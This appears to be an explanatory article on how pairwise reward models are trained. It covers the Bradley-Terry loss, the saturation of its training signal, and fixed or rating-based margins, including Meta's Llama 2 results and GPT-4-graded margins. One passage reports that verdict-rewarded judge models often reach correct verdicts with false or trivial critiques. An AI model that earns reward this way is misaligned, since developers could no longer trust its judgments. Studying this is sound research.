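# Reward saturation and margin bonuses in pairwise training of reward models

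## How reward models learn from pairs of responses

A reward model scores responses written by an AI system. Developers use the scores to train that system further, or to pick the best of several answers. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked one response as better. Training pushes the better response's score above the other's, but the push weakens as the gap widens, so the model learns almost nothing more from a pair it already separates clearly. This is called saturation. Margins and margin bonuses are meant to counter it. A margin sets a gap that the scores have to exceed before the training loss becomes small, and a margin bonus adds extra reward for a wider gap. Researchers have tried several versions of both, and one question they are studying is whether improving one quality, such as how outstanding a response is, worsens others,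 such as correctness or safety.

### What the scores are for

Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, called the policy in this step, writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and developers use the scores to update the policy.

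Reinforcement learning needs far too many scores for people to provide them all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, and a reward model supplied the rest of the feedback.

A reward model can also choose among finished responses, a method called best-of-N sampling. The language model writes, say, 16 responses to a question, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This choice depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning is also sensitive to their size.

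### Why people compare instead of grading

Reward models learn from comparisons rather than grades from 1 to 10 because people grade inconsistently. One person may give a 7 to a response that another would give a 5, and the same person's grading may drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Their contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which they preferred, typically taking three to five seconds to answer.

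They also tested whether comparisons are easier to learn from, not just easier for people to give. They trained the reward model on the true total reward of each clip, in effect a perfect grade, instead of on comparisons. Comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. So human inconsistency is not the only reason to use comparisons, though the evidence for this second reason comes from robotics tasks rather than text.

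OpenAI applied the method to instruction-following language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the InstructGPT models. People ranked several responses to the same prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs. Four responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. In each preference pair, the better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

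A bare comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. A slightly better response and a vastly better one produce the same label unless annotators also record this difference, called preference strength.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To train on such labels, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

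P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, derives the version that reward models use. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network's output, so one writes each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

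where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Let Δ stand for the score gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Training looks for the model weights under which the choices that people actually made are most probable. That is the same as making the average of

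−log σ(Δ)

as small as possible over all the pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, or the plain loss for short, since the variants with margins and weights all start from it.

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the gap is 1, the model's probability for the human choice is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

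Adding 100 to both scores gives 102 and 101. The gap is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. In general, (r_i + k) − (r_j + k) = r_i − r_j for any constant k, so adding the same constant to both scores never affects the loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the loss doesn't set a score at which a response counts as acceptable. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling their rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training a policy.

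Stretching the scores does change the loss. If the same two responses score 4 and 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13, although their order has not changed.

This is reasonable to encourage as long as the labels are right, but often they are not. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that accuracy on some older preference datasets reaches at most 60% to 70%, because the annotators disagree. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person picks the lower-scoring response approaches zero as the gap in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. They assumed instead that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

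### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs its score directly as a number. Developers usually build one by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into the score. Developers then train the language model and the layer together with the plain loss.

A generative reward model writes a judgment in words and ends with a score or a verdict, such as "A is better". The simplest kind is an ordinary language model given instructions on how to judge. If the model scores each response separately, the difference between the scores is a gap that training can widen, but a verdict alone provides no such gap.

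It is not settled whether scalar or generative reward models are better. *GRAM* (2025) found that generative models generalized better to data unlike their training data, but according to Lambert's textbook, they tend to score lower than scalar models on reward-model benchmarks. In the table published in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, ranked first with 84.1%. Generative models took several of the places just behind it, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table is weak evidence about which kind is better.

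Developers often train generative reward models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each preference pair, the model writes several judgments; *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), for example, used eight. In the simplest scheme, a judgment gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Suppose six of the eight verdicts are right. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right judgment gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The update makes the model more likely to write the right judgments and less likely to write the wrong ones, within limits that stop it from changing too much at once.

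When the reward depends only on the verdict, a model can earn it half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique, meaning one that was false or focused on trivial points. They report 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Another language model judged the critiques by comparing each with a human one, but its accuracy was checked on only 49 examples, so the exact figures are uncertain. The paper's remedy was to give a reward above 1 when the verdict was correct and the critique also matched the human one.

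### Pairwise accuracy and the benchmarks

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap between the two scores. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model scored a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat 4.48 and a copy with one wrong word 4.47. This pair counts as fully correct, just as it would with scores of 10 and 1. A method that widens gaps without reordering any responses therefore does not change pairwise accuracy.

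RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 pairs in four main categories:

- Chat (358 pairs) sets good open-ended answers against clearly weaker ones, for instance answers with a rating of 10 against answers with a rating of 1.
- Chat-Hard (456 pairs) has answers of similar quality, along with trick pairs in which the rejected response looks polished but answers a slightly different question.
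- Safety (740 pairs) checks that refusals of dangerous or offensive requests score above compliance, and also that answers score above refusals when a harmless request merely contains an alarming word.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against code with bugs, and correct solutions to mathematical problems against wrong ones.

In the original RewardBench results, the best open model already scored 96.9% on Chat, which left little room for improvement, and 76.8% on Chat-Hard. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

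RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and separates substance from style. In most of its pairs, the same language model wrote both responses, and the rejected one contains an error that is easy to miss. Each response comes in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), so every chosen version can be compared with every rejected version. "Hard" accuracy covers the comparisons in which the rejected response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, one of the strongest models of the time, averaged 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on these comparisons, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

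RewardBench 2 offers four responses to most prompts, only one of them right, so guessing gets 25%. Its six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether the response stays on the question) and ties. Only the ties domain uses the size of the gaps between scores. Its prompts have several right answers, such as red or green for a prompt that asks for a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on ties if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

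Malik and colleagues also tested how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance in use. Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, they trained policies with 17 reward models. Low scores identified the poor reward models, but scores could not be used to rank the rest, because models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some high-scoring models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. A gain of a few points in accuracy is therefore better evidence of improvement in best-of-N sampling than in reinforcement learning.

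### Four meanings of "margin"

Papers in this field use "margin" for four different quantities, and a finding about one of them need not hold for another.

"Margin" often means the observed score gap, Δ. Lambert uses it this way when he advises readers to watch whether the "reward margin" grows during training, as do Malik and colleagues in their scoring of ties. This kind of margin is a measurement and does not affect training.

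A margin in the strict sense is a number m subtracted from the gap inside the loss, which becomes −log σ(Δ − m). *UltraFeedback* (2023), which presents a dataset of responses with ratings, sets m to the difference between the two responses' ratings. Suppose the pair with scores 2 and 1 had ratings of 5 and 2. Then m is 3, Δ − m is −2, and the loss is 2.13, compared with 0.31 without the margin. The model ranks the pair correctly, but the loss is as large as the plain loss would be if the model had ranked the pair in the wrong order by two points. Meta used a margin of this kind for its Llama 2 models.

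The margin bonus is used in reinforcement learning, where it can be added to a reward. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses a reward that is close to a pure margin bonus. It equals the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, plus a fixed amount if the preferred response reaches the correct final answer. The reward increases with the gap between the scores, and the gap doesn't have to exceed a threshold.

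Finally, some papers multiply the plain loss by a weight, usually the preference strength, and call that weight a margin. With a weight of 3, the pair with scores 2 and 1 has a loss of 3 × 0.313 ≈ 0.94. The weight makes the pair count for more but subtracts nothing from its score gap, so "weighted loss" is the better name.

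## Why the training signal fades once responses are separated

Saturation occurs because the plain loss flattens as the score gap between two responses widens. Training adjusts a reward model's weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, so the updates shrink.

### The size of the push

The plain loss, −log σ(Δ), equals log(1 + e^−Δ). Its derivative with respect to the gap is

−e^−Δ / (1 + e^−Δ) = −σ(−Δ).

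The derivative is negative, so a wider gap lowers the loss. Its size, σ(−Δ), measures how strongly a pair pushes its two scores apart. Because σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), it is also the probability the model gives to the response the annotator rejected.

| Score gap Δ | Plain loss | Push σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

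The loss gradient with respect to the reward gap is about 1/75 as large for a pair with a gap of 5 as for a tied pair. In an idealized model where a gap starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the size of this gradient, it reaches 1 after 2.7 units of training time, 3 after 22 and 5 after 152. In a real network, all the pairs share the same weights, so their gaps don't grow independently, but the slowdown is similar.

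How much a pair changes the weights also depends on how differently its two scores respond to a weight change. If two responses differ by one wrong word, most weight changes move both scores together. The gap between the scores can then stay near zero for a long time, even though the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is close to 0.5 in magnitude. Fading explains why well-separated pairs stop moving, but not why pairs like this fail to separate.

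### Gradual and abrupt saturation

The plain loss saturates gradually. At a reward gap of 0.1, the gradient with respect to the gap still has a magnitude of 0.475, about 70 times its magnitude at a gap of 5.

Saturation is abrupt when a reward model is itself trained by reinforcement learning and earns a fixed reward, say 1, for putting the two responses in the right order. A gap of 0.1 and a gap of 5 both earn 1. Once the order is right, a wider gap brings no further reward, however narrow the current one is. (Under GRPO, a group in which every attempt gets the order right produces no update.)

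With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Δ), the training signal also ends abruptly. The gradient with respect to the reward gap Δ has magnitude 1 until Δ reaches 1, then drops to zero.

### A margin moves the curve

With a margin m, the loss is −log σ(Δ − m) and the push is σ(m − Δ), which is the original curve moved m units to the right. With m = 3, the pushes at gaps of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 are 0.95, 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.12. A pair with a gap of 3 therefore gets the same push as a tied pair gets without a margin. At a gap of 8 the push falls to 0.007, so the margin delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. In the idealized case above, the gap reaches 5 after 12 units of training, compared with 152 without the margin.

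A margin mostly strengthens the training signal on pairs that the model already has in the right order. At a reward gap of 5, a margin of 3 multiplies the signal by about 18. At a gap of −3, where the model is badly wrong, the same margin raises the signal by only 5%, because the signal was already 0.95 and can't exceed 1.

When the gap Δ is large, the plain loss is almost equal to e^−Δ, so subtracting a margin m from the gap multiplies the loss by about e^m, which is about 20 for m = 3. On well-separated pairs, a margin therefore works much like a weight. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) shows that the margin would cancel out of its guarantees if the loss were exactly exponential. A weight of 20 would also multiply the gradient by 20 on tied and misordered pairs, which a margin does not do.

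### Is the fading a fault?

One view is that the fading signal is a problem, because a slight preference and a strong one carry the same label. The final score gaps may therefore depend more on how easily the model can tell two responses apart than on how much better one of them is. Clumsy formatting might lower a response's score by 5 points, while a serious but subtle error lowers it by half a point. Reinforcement learning would use those scores unchanged. A margin based on preference strength would supply the missing information about how much better one response is.

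The opposing view is that the push ought to fade. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, the expected loss is

−0.7 log σ(Δ) − 0.3 log σ(−Δ),

and its derivative is σ(Δ) − 0.7. The loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.7, which gives Δ = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. There the push from the majority, 0.7 × 0.3, exactly balances the push from the minority, 0.3 × 0.7. A larger gap would overstate the preference. Fading also leaves more of each update to pairs that the model hasn't yet learned, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls "implicit hard-example mining".

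On this second view, the plain loss does record preference strength, through disagreement. A 55% preference leads to a gap of 0.20 and a 95% preference to a gap of 2.94. But people can agree widely on a weak preference. For example, nearly everyone may prefer the version of an essay without a typo while thinking it only slightly better.

The Bradley-Terry model rules this case out by assumption. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the model. Each response has a true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a small true difference always produces a lot of disagreement. Whether the plain loss captures the strength of a preference therefore depends on whether real annotators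 behave this way, and the typo example suggests they sometimes don't.

Hard-example mining also has a drawback, because the hard examples include the mislabeled ones. If a pair is mislabeled and the model scores it correctly, with a gap of −5, its gradient is about 150 times as large as that of a correctly labeled pair at +5. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, and building this into the loss reduces the size of the gradient at −5 from 0.99 to about 0.11.

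Sun and colleagues also question whether the size of the gap matters, arguing that a reward model only has to preserve the order of the true rewards. Preserving the order is enough for best-of-N sampling, but not for reinforcement learning in general.

### What a margin costs when people disagree

Take the 70% preference again and apply a margin of 1 to every label, whichever response wins. The expected loss becomes

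−0.7 log σ(Δ − 1) − 0.3 log σ(−Δ − 1).

At the old optimum of Δ = 0.85, the two sides no longer balance because the margin strengthens the majority's push proportionally more than the minority's. The minority's labels contradict the model's order, so their push was already strong and had less room to grow. The new balance is at Δ = 1.43, which implies that 81% of people prefer A.

| People who prefer A | Best gap, no margin | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
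|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 (implies 55%) | 0.37 (59%) | 1.55 (83%) |
| 70% | 0.85 (70%) | 1.43 (81%) | 3.29 (96%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99%) |

The order is the same in every row, so pairwise accuracy would not reveal the distortion. A uniform margin also works against its purpose under the first view. The gap for a 90% preference is 11 times the gap for a 55% preference without a margin, but only about 3 times with a margin of 3. The margin has to vary with preference strength to distinguish "slightly better" from "far better".

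A fixed margin is statistically correct in one setting, where annotators can declare ties and their choices follow the Rao-Kupper model, a standard extension of Bradley-Terry. In this model, the probability of a clear win is σ(Δ − m), and ties take up the remaining probability. The loss for a clear win is then exactly the margin loss. But ties have their own loss term, which pulls the scores together, and a reward model trained with a margin on wins alone lacks that term. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) fits a Bradley-Terry model with ties and analyzes how leaving them out biases estimates of preference strength. It had no human dataset with ties to test on, so the size of the bias in practice remains unclear.

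### Data that the model can separate perfectly

The gap of 0.85 is correct only if the dissenting 30% appear in the data, and often they don't. Sun and colleagues point out that reward-model datasets typically compare each response only once, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. They contrast this with a public chatbot ranking that has 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 matches per model. When each pair has one label, every preference looks unanimous, so the model can learn about disagreement only by generalizing across similar pairs.

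A large network may fit every label. Data are separable if some setting of the weights gives the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one in every pair. Doubling all the scores then doubles every gap and lowers every pair's loss. Two pairs with gaps of 1 and 2 have an average loss of 0.22. With gaps of 2 and 4, the average is 0.07, and with gaps of 10 and 20 it is 0.00002. No finite set of scores minimizes the loss, because scaling the scores up always lowers it further.

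A margin doesn't change this. Mohri and Zhong show that a model that can scale its scores freely can satisfy any finite margin on such data. The margin only affects how wide the score gaps get before training ends.

Early stopping means ending training while the loss on the training pairs is still falling, usually because results on held-out pairs have stopped improving. Held-out loss is a useful warning because a held-out pair that the model gets wrong by 5 points has a loss of about 5, and stretching the scores increases that loss. Stopping leaves finite gaps, but their size depends partly on the learning rate and the length of training. In the idealized case, 22 units of training produce a gap of 3 without a margin and 5.8 with a margin of 3.

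Regularization adds a penalty that grows with the weights or the scores. If the penalty is (λ/2)Δ², where Δ is the score gap, the gap stops growing when the push from the training loss equals λΔ. This happens at a gap of 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01. With λ = 0.1, adding a margin of 1 raises the stopping point to 2.24. The margin therefore partly offsets the penalty when a developer uses both.

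Other methods target overconfidence more directly:

- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. Its loss includes a penalty that becomes steeper as the probability approaches 1, which guarantees a finite best gap.
- *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) updates the labels during training, using the model's own predicted probabilities. If a label of 1 becomes 0.8, the best gap for that pair is no longer infinite but 1.39. Pairs that the model has rarely seen change its scores very little.

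### When the plain loss recovers true differences

With enough data, minimizing the plain loss finds the true gaps if some set of scores reproduces all the true preference probabilities. A "true gap" here is the log-odds of people's choices, as in the 70% example. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected plain loss equals a constant plus a measure of the distance between the true probabilities and the model's, averaged over the pairs that people compare. Minimizing the loss therefore brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the true ones by this measure.

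The condition is hard to meet because the score gaps have to add up. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the gap between A and C must be 1.69, which means 84% must prefer A to C. If the real figure is 75%, no scores fit all three comparisons, and training can only find scores that approximate them.

The compromise can reverse a preference. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small. With ε = 0.1, a majority of 52.5% prefers A to B. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it beats C by a wider margin. Without the comparisons between B and C, A would score higher. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry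 model, the fitted rewards depend on which responses were sampled for comparison.

Developers can make the condition hold by choosing where the responses come from. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from a "good" source and the rejected response comes independently from a "bad" one. The true score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the good source to its probability under the bad source.

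Suppose the chosen response is the best of N samples from a language model, and the rejected one is a single separate sample. The reward gap between a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the 60th is then (N − 1) × ln 1.5. For the same two responses, that is 0.41 when N = 2 and 3.24 when N = 9. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) also finds that gaps grow linearly with N, and recommends a larger N to make the reward easier to learn. Developers can therefore widen gaps by changing the data, without changing the loss, and a "true" gap partly depends on how the dataset was built.

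Large reward gaps are the hardest to estimate from comparisons. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a neural network trained with the plain loss converges to the true rewards up to a constant. But in their bound, the error in the gap is roughly the error in the preference probability p divided by p(1 − p). An error of 0.01 in p therefore becomes an error of 0.04 in the gap when p is 0.5, and about 1 when p is 0.99. Preferences of 99% and 99.9% are nearly indistinguishable in a sample of labels, although their gaps differ by 2.3. Using the same margin for every pair can't overcome this limit of binary comparisons because it adds no information. Sun and colleagues conclude that people should compare responses of fairly similar quality.

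In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) conclude that clear preferences help. This seems to contradict the results above, but they study how well a model picks the best response rather than how well it measures reward gaps. Their bound on the reward lost through wrong picks is proportional to the model's squared error raised to the power 1/3. If near-ties for first place are rare, the exponent rises to 1/(3 − 2α), where α runs from 0 to 1 as preferences get clearer. For a squared error of 0.001 and α = 0.5, the bound shrinks from about 0.1 to 0.03, ignoring constants. Their "margin condition" describes the data and does not subtract a margin inside the loss.

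### Whether correct ranking requires a margin

Mohri and Zhong make the strongest theoretical claim for margins, that correct ranking can't be guaranteed without them. They consider models that can produce only tiny score gaps for some pair of very similar responses. If the largest possible gap is 0.01, the lowest achievable loss on that pair is 0.688, while a model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.693. A model can therefore have a nearly minimal loss without ranking the pair correctly.

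Their bound for the margin loss formally avoids this problem, but it includes an extra term for margins the model can't reach. For the pair just described and a margin of 1, that term is 0.994, on a scale where 1 means the ranking may be entirely wrong. So the margin barely improves the guarantee in the case that motivates it. They also show that the plain loss is enough when the data are finite and separable. The theorem is better read as a warning about near-identical responses than as a general argument for margins.

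Their more modest practical proposal is to scale the margin to how different the two responses are in meaning. They tested it on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On UltraFeedback, using Llama-3-8B, plain DPO ranked 76.6% of clearly distinct pairs correctly, compared with 78.0% for SimPO, which uses a fixed margin, and 79.0% for the scaled margin. On the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, the figures were 59%, 65% and 70%, respectively. SimPO differs from DPO in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of a fixed margin.

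In one controlled test on 100 pairs of near-identical responses, training with the scaled margin ended with a wider gap than plain DPO, about 6.3 against 1.7. This is puzzling because the scaled margin should be close to zero on such pairs, which would make the two losses almost the same.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

If annotators give numerical ratings, a developer can fit the ratings directly instead of using the logistic loss. A pointwise loss fits each rating separately, while a pairwise squared loss, (Δ − d)², fits the reward gap Δ to the rated difference d. With d = 3, the squared loss has zero gradient at a gap of 3 and narrows any larger gap. The logistic loss with a margin of m = 3 still widens the gap at that point, with a gradient of magnitude 0.5, because a margin only moves the point at which the gradient fades.

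Pointwise training can also produce good rankings. If each score is off by at most e, the gap between two scores is off by at most 2e, so every pair with a true gap above 2e is ranked correctly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a related bound for average errors.

In simulations, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Pointwise or Pairwise*) found that pointwise fitting did better when ratings had no component that depended only on the prompt, and that pairwise fitting overtook it as that component grew. Ratings often contain such a component, for instance because every answer to a hard question gets low marks. Subtracting one rating from another cancels it, whereas a pointwise model has to learn it or lose accuracy. But subtraction also discards information about absolute quality, and it can make the estimates noisier if the sampled responses to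 each prompt are very similar.

They also tested both methods on 1,000 prompts, each with 1,000 responses from a small Llama model, using ratings from three existing reward models. With 64 or more rated responses per training prompt, the pairwise method chose better responses on unseen prompts for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced the reward lost through wrong choices by 10% to 24%. The ratings came from models rather than people, and both methods used simple linear scorers. They leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model.

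## Llama 2: margins set from human ratings

Later work on margins often starts from the loss that Meta used for Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023. The margin in that loss is larger when a human annotator preferred the chosen response more strongly. Meta dropped the margin a year later for Llama 3, but the original experiment is still useful because Meta reported results by preference strength.

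### From ratings to margins

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators made about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different versions of the model, and had to pick one. The annotator then rated the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure".

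The loss for each pair was −log σ(Δ − m), where m depended only on this rating. Meta tried two settings:

| Rating of the chosen response | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 |

The margins were meant to teach the reward model to score two responses further apart when they differ more. With the large margin, a pair rated "significantly better" needs a score gap of 4 before its gradient is as small as that of a near-tie with a gap of 1.

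### Accuracy with and without the margin

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and tested the margin on the helpfulness model. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each version ordered correctly.

| Rating | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
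| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The largest gain is on the clearest pairs, where the large margin cut the error rate from 20.9% to 19.3%. Most of that gain came with the small margin. Tripling the margins raised accuracy on these pairs by only 0.3 points and lowered it on the near-ties by 0.7 points, so average accuracy fell slightly.

These differences are small enough for chance to matter. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch, and even if the helpfulness test set contains 14,000 pairs, the sampling error on each average is about 0.4 points. Comparing models on the same pairs reduces the error, but Touvron and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs. Accuracy on the near-ties also rose 0.5 points with the small margin, although their own margin was zero. That gain could be an indirect effect of the margins on other pairs,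 or noise.

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model, which supports using a margin. But as the chat model improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good responses, so clear pairs became rarer and the share of near-ties rose sharply. The margin loss is identical to the plain loss for near-ties.

### Scores that split into two groups

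Touvron and colleagues also plotted the scores each version gave the test responses. With a margin, the scores moved toward the extremes and formed a high group and a low group. The large margin made the split more pronounced.

Accuracy hardly changed, so the wider spread of scores didn't come from predicting people's preferences much better. The model still ranked more than a third of the test pairs in the wrong order, and more extreme scores probably make many of those errors larger.

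Part of the split may be an effect of the plot's scale. Elsewhere in the paper, Touvron and colleagues pass scores through the logistic function, which maps them to a 0-to-1 scale. If the original scores form a bell curve centered on zero, the mapped scores form two humps once the original standard deviation exceeds about 1.4, because high scores pile up near 1 and low ones near 0. If the plot uses this scale, stretching the scores could have produced the split on its own.

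Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Meta used in the next stage of training, can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards. They suggested further work on calibration. Before running PPO, they converted the scores back from the 0-to-1 scale and "whitened" them, shifting and rescaling them to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

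Whitening removes a uniform stretch in the scores, but not a wider gap between good and bad responses. If four responses score −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the top two are 0.89 apart after whitening. If a margin pushes the top two away from the bottom two, so that the scores become −3.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the top two are only 0.33 apart after whitening, and the policy gains less from turning a good response into the best one. Touvron and colleagues did not report policies trained with and without the margin, so this remained an unconfirmed concern.

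### What Meta did next

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta removed the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew. The paper gives no figures. One plausible explanation is that a larger dataset contains more pairs that resemble one another, so the model can learn from annotators' disagreements which preferences are weak.

Annotators for Llama 3 still rated preference strength in four steps, but Meta used the ratings to filter the data, training only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". This amounts to weighting each pair's loss by 1 or 0. A margin would also vary less across the remaining pairs, since their two ratings would have had margins of 3 and 2 under Llama 2's large setting.

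Other developers haven't settled on a way to use the ratings either. Lambert writes that the most common practice is to reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected".

### Margins supplied by GPT-4

Many preference datasets have no strength ratings. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could supply them. They had GPT-4 sort a subset of pairs from HH, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, into four grades modeled closely on Meta's. They then trained one reward model with margins based on the grades and a baseline without margins.

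The margins raised accuracy from 64.26% to 65.56% on the pairs GPT-4 had graded, and from 60.77% to 61.68% on the HH test set. The 0.9-point gain on HH may not carry over to stronger models, because the baseline was weak. In the same paper, a reward model built on Llama-7B-chat reached 71.68% on HH without margins.

GPT-4's grades may also have served as a check on the human labels. If GPT-4 graded the response a person chose only slightly higher than the other, or no higher, the pair got little or no margin and counted for less. Some of the improvement could therefore come from giving less weight to doubtful labels rather than from a longer-lasting training signal.

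### Margins without labels

Qin and colleagues also proposed a method that needs no strength labels. It computes the average score gap, μ, for each batch of 128 training pairs. Pairs with a gap below μ get a margin of μ, and the others use the plain loss.

If the average gap is 1 and is treated as fixed during the update, a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets a push of 0.62 instead of 0.38, while a pair with a gap of 2 stays at 0.12. If the average later rises to 5, a pair with a gap of 4 gets a push of 0.73 instead of 0.02. The margin grows as training widens the gaps, so pairs in the right order but with below-average gaps still get a strong push.

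Qin and colleagues tried this with five base models on six preference datasets.

| Base model | HH accuracy, plain loss | HH accuracy, batch margin | Average gain over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 58.92% | 65.23% | 2.1 points |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-chat | 69.42% | 69.96% | 0.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 67.59% | 68.48% | 0.9 points |
| Pythia-2.8B | 68.40% | 68.71% | 1.1 points |
| Llama-7B-chat | 71.68% | 71.95% | 0.4 points |

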